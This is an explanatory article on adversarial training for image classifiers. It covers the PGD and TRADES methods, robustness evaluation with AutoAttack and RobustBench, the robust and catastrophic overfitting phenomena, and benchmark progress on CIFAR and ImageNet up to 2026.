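# Robust overfitting and the slow rise of robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers

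## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that has been altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network then misclassifies. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of its training images, made anew against the current network at each step. This helps a good deal, but the protection carries over poorly to images outside the training set. Late in training, the protection even declines on new images while the network keeps improving on the attacked training images, a decline researchers call robust overfitting.

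### Small changes that mislead a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of pictures, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. A network still classified 51% of one set of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them barely readable to people, but it got none right after the much smaller changes found by the search. Many of the altered images also misled networks that had a different design or had been trained on a separate half of the data, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

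Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why this happens. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of *n* input values by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. This change grows with the number of input values, and an image has thousands. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and they turned it into an attack. For each input value, the attacker computes whether raising it would increase the loss (a measure of how far the network's output is from the right label, which training lowers), then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step.

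How much an attacker may change is a matter of convention, and all results depend on it. A threat model states the set of changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows of the model. In the work discussed here the attacker usually knows everything, including the network's parameters, which researchers call the white-box setting. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed, and there are two common ways to measure a change:

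- The L∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value.
- The L2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each value, add the squares and take the root.

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. CIFAR-100 has images of the same kind in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has far more photographs, which are larger and divided into a thousand classes. The usual L∞ budget per colour value is 8/255 of the full range on both CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use the whole L2 budget by changing every value by a little over 2/255, or by changing a single value by half the full range. Changing every value by 8/255, the full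 L∞ budget, gives an L2 size of about 1.7, so each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't.

### Training as repeated search and repair

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

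$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the change and *S* for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that does most harm to this network on this image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters for which even that worst change does little harm. If the whole expression came close to zero, the network would have coverage, meaning that it would behave correctly on every attack in the allowed set, including those nobody has found.

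No one can compute either half exactly. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all images of the relevant kind, and a trainer has only the training images, so a sum over those takes its place. The true maximum is out of reach for a network of useful size, so an attack stands in for it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several small steps where Goodfellow and colleagues took one large one:

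$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 103. At each step it computes which direction would raise the loss and moves the value by 2 that way. If that direction is up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is outside the range, so the projection sets it back to 108. It stays there until changes elsewhere in the image reverse the direction, and then it drops to 106. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20 and the range is only 16 wide, so the value can reach either edge from any starting point and still turn back. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move this way at once. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used these settings on CIFAR-10; Mądry and colleagues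 had trained with seven steps of the same size.

To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about what such attacks can find, but as they acknowledged, it does not rule out rare, isolated changes to an image that raise the loss much more.

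After PGD produces an attacked image, the trainer updates the parameters as usual, using the attacked image in place of the original. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, supports this shortcut because, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case point gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

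Each training step therefore generates new adversarial examples and then updates the network to classify them correctly. The examples have to be new because each update changes the network, and an image that misled the old parameters may not mislead the new ones. Szegedy and colleagues had kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it. Mądry and colleagues generated a new example from a new random start each time an image was used in training. The examples also have to come from an attack rather than from random alteration. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly altered digits as a control, and it still misclassified 86% or more of attacked digits, against 17.9% for a network trained on attacks. Training on an attack that is too weak can also fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large budget, the network fitted those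 particular attacks and showed no resistance to PGD.

In this sense, adversarial training is a form of patching, because it repairs the model at every step of a long run by training it on attacks already found. The question behind most research on robust overfitting is whether this patching also protects the model against attacks it was not trained on.

The repeated search adds a lot of computation to training. An ordinary training step runs the network forward once and backward once to get the gradients. Every step of PGD adds another forward and backward pass. With a ten-step attack, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, by the count in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The factor would be higher if the attack's backward passes had to compute gradients for the parameters as well as the image. If one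 forward pass is one unit of computation, an ordinary step takes about 3 units and an adversarial one about 27, of which the attack takes 20. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor.

### TRADES

Two measures describe the resulting network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder. An image counts towards robust error either because the network gets it wrong from the start, or because the network gets it right but a change within the budget would tip it into another class. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method on this split. Their method,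 TRADES, uses the loss

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\Big]$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output on the original image and *f*(*x*′) its output on the attacked one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the two outputs, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the images. It makes no use of the correct label, so a trainer can also apply it to images that nobody has labelled.

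The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Researchers report the two figures together because raising robust accuracy can lower clean accuracy, as it did for this network and this amount of data.

### Why early measurements were unreliable

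Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An evaluator who runs attacks and counts the images still classified correctly gets only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more mistakes. A weak attack therefore makes a weak model look robust, and a developer who wants a good result has little reason to look for a better attack. Certified defences instead prove a lower bound.

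Many published defences looked strong for this reason. PGD needs gradients that point towards harmful changes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, which made harmful changes harder to find but did not remove them. Where a defence passed the image through a step without a usable gradient, the researchers ran that step unchanged on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh in part. The four tested on CIFAR-10 kept 9% accuracy or less when used alone. The other two defences did not hide gradients. Both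 were forms of adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from major conferences. Most of these defences added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques and were generally simpler than those the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

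### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Comparing hundreds of models requires a test that runs without an expert. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
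- **APGD with the DLR loss** repairs a flaw in the first attack. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero and the attack stops moving. A developer can produce this effect just by multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The DLR loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so the constant cancels. The attack aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
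- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, where the APGD attacks look for the most harmful change within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so hidden gradients do not stop it.

Results for three CIFAR-10 models show why one attack is not enough to measure robustness. The figures are accuracies in per cent at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

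| | Mądry and colleagues' network | Atzmon and colleagues' defence (2019) | Xiao and colleagues' defence (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 40.0 |
| APGD, DLR | 44.3 | 41.2 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| All four together | 44.0 | 40.2 | 18.5 |
| Earlier reported figure | 47.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |

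On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On each of the other two models, at least one attack fails almost completely while another exposes the weakness. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for the remaining model the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

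The right-hand column shows why. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output changes abruptly and its gradients are of little use. Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence along with twelve others. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noticed that Square Attack did much better on it than the attacks with full access to the network, which should not happen if the gradients are sound. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of the one AutoAttack uses, accuracy fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

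RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models. Since a fixed test cannot handle every defence, Croce and colleagues limited which models they would admit. A model must have gradients that are not generally zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimization loop while it classifies. They conceded that these restrictions might bias the leaderboard, but preferred that to unreliable figures. A public paper must describe the method, and the developers must share the trained model so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. Entries without a shared model can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. AutoAttack issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy measured by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. If anyone finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower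 accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy, but they are probably close for adversarially trained networks because the attacks can use those networks' gradients.

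### The robust generalization gap

RobustBench reports accuracy on test images only. To see how much of a network's robustness carries over from the images it trained on, researchers subtract:

robust generalization gap = robust accuracy on training images − robust accuracy on test images

Robust accuracy on the training and test images must be measured with the same attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which defines the gap in this way, normally uses ten-step PGD. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a gap of about 50 points for a wide network on CIFAR-10. The network fitted its training images completely, even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its resistance to attack generalized much less well than its ability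 to recognize the objects.

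## Robust overfitting in the training curves

The 50-point gap that *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* reports for a wide network on CIFAR-10 did not appear in the same 2018 experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Robust test accuracy on MNIST reached about 90%, and robust test error stayed close to robust training error. The CIFAR-10 gap was odd because well-tuned networks of this type seldom overfit much on standard image datasets. Schmidt and colleagues took it as a sign that robust classification needs more training images, and proved that it does for some simple artificial data.

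Rice and colleagues studied when the gap between robust training error and robust test error opens, whereas work two years earlier had focused on its size. They found that robust test error reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises.

### The CIFAR-10 curve

Their main example is a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. They trained it against ten-step PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). They started the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust training error kept falling. Nearly half the run therefore made the network worse at resisting attacks on new images.

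While robust test error rose, clean test error fell from 13.9% when the network was most robust to 13.4% at the end of training. Training loss and clean accuracy both improved steadily, so tracking only those two would not have revealed the robust overfitting.

The researchers published their training logs in a code repository, *robust overfitting*, so readers can follow the reversal epoch by epoch. One log covers ResNet-18, a smaller network with 18 layers, trained with a single cut in the learning rate around epoch 60. All figures below except the loss are error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

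| Epoch | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust test loss | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58, before the cut | 54.0 | 53.1 | 1.43 | 25.2 |
| 60, just after it | 47.7 | 48.3 | 1.27 | 20.2 |
| 64, lowest robust test error | 43.7 | 47.4 | 1.25 | 18.9 |
| 109, last | 36.1 | 51.9 | 1.50 | 16.7 |

Before the learning rate cut, there was no gap between robust training error and robust test error. The cut immediately lowered every error, and for a few epochs the network improved on both training and test images. Over the remaining 45 epochs, robust training error fell by another 7.6 points while robust test error rose by 4.5. The robust test loss ended higher than it had been before the cut.

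Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, examined which test images a ResNet-18 stops classifying robustly in this phase. They compared the network at its most robust epoch with the same network at the end of training. On average over ten runs, 10.2% of the test images had become vulnerable to attacks within the budget by the end, while 3.3% had become robust. The final network still classified more than 95% of the newly vulnerable images correctly without an attack.

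### How low the training error gets

Robust training error goes to nearly zero in only some networks, although descriptions of robust overfitting often say that it does so in general. The wide network of 2018 fit its training images completely, but the ResNet-18 in the log still failed on 36% of its attacked training images when the run ended. A network of that size reaches a much lower robust training error with more cuts in the learning rate. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs with three cuts, which ended at 10.7% robust error on training images and 62.8% on test images. Some variants used a smoother activation function (the function that each unit applies to its summed input), and their robust training error fell to between 3% and 6%.

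In the log, robust test error began to rise while the network was still misclassifying almost 44% of its attacked training images. Robust test accuracy can therefore start to decline well before the network fits its training data almost perfectly, and any explanation that depends on a complete fit has to account for this early start.

### Other image collections and other attacks

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every image dataset they tried, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. The table shows robust test error as a percentage.

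| Images | Budget | Lowest | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row has the largest rise but is the weakest evidence. Training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, and the researchers continued training a released robust model at a low learning rate instead of starting from scratch. The model's robust error began at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and then rose, with swings of about nine points even in the last epochs. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse in general, not only under attack. For a second ImageNet model, trained against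 L2 perturbations, robust error rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, but the paper gives three different figures for the perturbation budget.

The choice of training method made little difference to robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Under TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, robust test error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. Under training with a one-step attack, it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. One of the four TRADES runs against L∞ changes showed no such rise, but it used a small network and a short schedule that ended before the network converged.

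### Learning rate and network size

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 begins directly after the first cut in the learning rate, but it also occurred under all four smoother schedules that Rice and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18, including one that lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs. These schedules made the curves smoother, but none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden cut. Adjusting that schedule helped only slightly. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced the lowest error from 46.7% to 46.0%.

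The SVHN runs suggest that robust overfitting depends on a low learning rate, whether or not training reached that rate through a cut. These runs started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut, and they began to overfit before any cut. In the L2 run, overfitting began after the ninth epoch.

In ordinary training, a network's test error typically falls as the network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is a large part of why researchers now build networks far bigger than the data seem to justify and train them for as long as they can. Training for longer also lets a network fit more complicated patterns, so one might expect it to help in the same way.

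Rice and colleagues adversarially trained Wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20 and found double descent in the final robust test error, which fell again as width increased beyond a factor of 5. At a factor of 10, the lowest error during training was 43.2% and the final error was 51.4%; at a factor of 20, they were 41.8% and 48.8%. But at every width, the network was less robust at the end of training than it had been earlier. Even the widest network's final error was higher than the 46.7% error of a ResNet-18 stopped at its best point in training.

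In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving slowly, or at least does not get worse, even after the network has memorized its training set, and the best checkpoint tends to be one of the last. Developers kept the habit of training to the end when they began using adversarial training. The habit looked safe judging by clean error, which for the CIFAR-10 network was lowest in the last epochs.

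### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A developer saves copies of the network during training, tests each on images held back from the training set, and keeps the most robust one. When Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the copy they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%. Selecting the copy with the lowest error on the test images would have given 46.7%. The "lowest" errors in their tables were selected on the test images, so they are only slightly too low.

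They then tried the usual cures for overfitting, each at its best setting, on the same ResNet-18:

- **Weight penalties** add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the parameters, measured by their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2).
- **Cutout** blanks out a random square of each training image.
- **Mixup** blends pairs of training images, along with their labels.
- **Added images** came from a pool of 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. They made up half of every training batch.

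| Method | Lowest robust test error | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-back images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| L2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Added images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

(For the L2 penalty, the paper's main table prints the rise as 55.2, which is a misprint. An appendix gives the final error as 51.4% but the rise as 8.8, which fits only the 55.2% used here.)

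None of these methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Stronger penalties removed the decline, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training images, so training and test error matched at a higher level. Cutout and mixup reduced the decline, but combining them with early stopping gained almost nothing over early stopping alone.

Added images are the exception, with a lowest error 6.5 points below that of early stopping alone. Their 6.9-point rise in the table also differs from the others because the curve did not climb steadily. After training error had levelled off, robust test error still swung over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, and the final figure is an average over such swings. Early stopping was still useful here for picking a good epoch. Later methods have done better than those in the table, usually by limiting how closely the network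 fits its training images.

### What early stopping did to earlier claims

By keeping the best checkpoint from training, Rice and colleagues got a lower robust error with plain PGD than with TRADES, which was considered a substantial advance over plain PGD in 2019. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The same type of network trained with plain PGD had an error of 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. Under Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack, the error was 43.2% for plain PGD and 45.0% for TRADES.

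The explanation is that the runs stopped at different points in training. The released TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended the run one epoch later, almost exactly where robust test error is lowest. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%, close to plain PGD's 51.4%. Earlier comparisons had therefore been between a TRADES network stopped near its best and a PGD network trained well past its best. On CIFAR-10, that difference alone changes robust error by about eight percentage points, more than the improvement most new methods claimed.

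Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains that new algorithms had made over PGD training since 2017. They showed this directly for TRADES but relied on published figures for the other methods they named, such as feature denoising and logit pairing. An outside test in April 2020 supported their conclusion. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released models, and according to the *robust overfitting* repository, PGD training with early stopping ranked fifth overall on CIFAR-10 and first among defences that used no additional data.

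Early stopping accounts for much of the improvement credited to TRADES, but "virtually all" was still somewhat too strong. In Lee and Chung's results, a ResNet-18 stopped at its best epoch averages 47.6% robust accuracy over ten runs with TRADES and 44.6% with plain PGD. TRADES therefore seems to have a real advantage of a few points on smaller networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. Because PGD takes a lot of compute, some developers train with a one-step attack instead, which can work for many epochs and then collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the training figures looked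 normal.

Pan repeated the run and saved the network every 100 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. The one-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images from then on. Pan also moved the parameters in a straight line from a robust state to a collapsed one. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% while the network lost about three quarters of its robustness, so minimizing the loss would do little to bring the network back to the robust state.

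*SORA* (2026) lists several ways to prevent the collapse, including random noise in the attack and penalties that keep gradients aligned within the budget. Pan's own method monitors robust accuracy on held-back images and, when it drops sharply, resets the parameters to a running average of their recent values. This removed the collapse in every run.

Running PGD on the training images reveals a catastrophic collapse but not robust overfitting. After a collapse, the network fails this test because it has overfitted to a weak attack. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting PGD on its training images while getting worse at resisting it on new ones. Rice and colleagues observed the two problems separately. Their one-step training collapsed when they used the recommended step size for a full-length run. With a smaller step size it did not collapse, but robust test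 error still rose by 6.1 points over the rest of the run.

### The effect in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find robust overfitting whenever they train in the standard way. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained at four L∞ budgets, with severe overfitting at the larger budgets and much milder overfitting at 2/255. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) reports a steep fall in robust test accuracy between epochs 100 and 150 for its unmodified network. In Lee and Chung's ten PGD runs, robust accuracy fell from 44.6% at the best epoch to 37.7% at the last. With TRADES, it fell from 47.6% to 44.0%.

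The most detailed recent figures come from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Most work on adversarial training uses SGD. AdamW is a common alternative, and Muon is a newer optimizer that developers have adopted for large language models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at 8/255, first for the best saved copy and then for the last.

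| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.1 → 43.8 | 41.8 → 36.7 | 47.0 → 45.1 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 46.5 → 38.7 | 44.6 → 44.2 | 49.4 → 44.8 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 20 | 45.1 → 40.1 | 44.8 → 44.2 | 49.7 → 47.7 |

Every combination lost some robustness by the end of training. The loss was under one point for AdamW on the two wide networks, but their best copies were about five points less robust than those trained with Muon. Networks trained with Muon lost less than those trained with SGD in all three cases, but one still lost 4.6 points. The paper concludes that a better optimizer does not remove robust overfitting by itself. Its practical advice is the same as in 2020, which is to hold back some images, measure robust accuracy on them during training, and keep the best copy.

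## Robust accuracy on public benchmarks, 2017 to 2026

Despite robust overfitting, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to almost 74% in 2024. The organizers rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack. After TRADES, the papers that raised the record most have Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng and Bartoldson as their first authors. The last of these is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

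The table shows the main steps and leaves out a few small ones. All the networks are Wide ResNets, and "34-10" means 34 layers and a width factor of 10. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Year | First author | Network | Images added to the original 50,000 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | 34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | Zhang (TRADES) | 34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
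| 2019 | Carmon | 28-10 | photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Gowal | 70-16 | photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 70-16 | photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | Wang | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Peng | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Bartoldson's network was still first on 2 April 2026. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 was from 2024.

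### Results since 2024

One higher result is not on the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and computes how they relate to one another. It reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of their tables) and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used 50 million synthetic images, a sixth as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used.

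Much of the gain came from longer training. The same type of network reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, and training for 10,000 epochs added the other 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues used the last checkpoint instead of stopping early, so with this many images a very long run did not cause the decline that Rice and colleagues had found. RobustBench does not list the network, so it has no record of outside attacks on it. But the network is a standard transformer trained with TRADES, without the kind of added component that has made AutoAttack overestimate the robustness of other models, so the figure is probably about as reliable as those for the best Wide ResNets.

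Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained classifiers to match the internal activations of a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise in steps. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 72.03% robust accuracy, which did not pass the record, against 71.31% for the same transformer without this addition.

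### The pace of improvement

Robust error on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.96% in 2017 to 26.29% in 2024, so the best network on the leaderboard now fails on fewer than half as many attacked test images as the first one did. The average yearly drop shrank from 7.7 points between 2017 and 2019 to 3.5 between 2019 and 2021 and 2.4 between 2021 and 2024. The share of the remaining error removed each year also fell, from about 15% to 9% and then 8%, so having less error left to remove does not fully explain the slowdown.

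Measuring progress from the low 2017 starting point exaggerates the contribution of new methods. Rice and colleagues' entry on RobustBench uses the 2017 PGD training method with early stopping and a wider network (WideResNet-34-20), and its robust accuracy is 53.42%. About 9 of the 30 points gained since 2017 therefore required no new training method. Robust error has fallen by 44% from that entry's level.

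The plateau since 2024 is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. The list includes only models that developers submit, and the best network of 2025 is not on it. Wu and colleagues also warn that many researchers may lack the computing resources for experiments like theirs. That would reduce the number of attempts to beat the record, even if higher robust accuracy were possible.

### How the training images divide the leaderboard

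Every record-setting model since Carmon's has been trained on more than the original 50,000 training images. The next table gives the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for several choices of added images.

| Added images | Best robust accuracy | Network | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.09 | 34-20 | 2024 |
| photographs | 66.56 | 70-16 | 2021 |
| 1 million synthetic | 64.58 | 106-16 | 2021 |
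| 20 million synthetic | 67.73 | 28-10 | 2024 |
| 50 million synthetic | 71.07 | 70-16, modified | 2023 |
| 100 million synthetic | 66.10 | 70-16 | 2021 |
| 300 million synthetic | 73.71 | 94-16 | 2024 |

The row for 100 million images is out of order because those images came from an earlier and poorer generator.

Robust accuracy has almost stopped rising for classifiers trained only on the original images. The best such entry reached 57.14% in 2020, 58.04% in 2022 and 58.09% in 2024. Huang and colleagues reached 57.71% without synthetic images in 2026, even though their classifier could use a diffusion model for guidance. The overall record rose by about eight points in the same years.

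Networks grew along with the image collections, so the overall trend in the table can't separate their effects, but some pairs of entries can. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same 70-16 design and got 65.87% with added photographs and 57.14% without them, a difference of almost nine points. A small 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50%, slightly more than the best large network trained on only the original images. Network size still matters once there are enough images. Wang and colleagues got 67.31% from a 28-10 network with 20 million synthetic images and 70.69% from a 70-16 network with 50 million, although the number of images changed as well.

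Wu and colleagues varied only the mix of original and synthetic images used to train a mid-sized vision transformer. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with original images only and 73.77% when nine in ten images were synthetic. They measured both with 40-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the figures are somewhat too high to compare directly with the leaderboard's. The 17-point gap may also overstate the benefit of the synthetic images, because the run on original images had no early stopping and probably lost some robustness to overfitting.

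### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was a network from Wang and colleagues that was trained with 50 million synthetic images and reached 42.66%. Without added images, the best figure rose only from 30.03% in 2020 to 32.52% in 2024, so here too most of the improvement comes from entries that used more images. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for their transformer.

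The ImageNet leaderboard has a different history. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy in the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software ranges from 29.22% for a 2019 entry to 59.68% for the top entry. *VanillaBench* reports that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used no additional training data, but the network designs changed a great deal. The 2019 entry is a ResNet-50, and the best ResNet-50 in the table reaches only 34.96%, while the top two entries are both large versions of Swin, a type of transformer. Huang and colleagues' best ImageNet result, 56.42%, is lower than these but comes from a smaller network. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so the 59.68% does not mean that classifiers resist attacks better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

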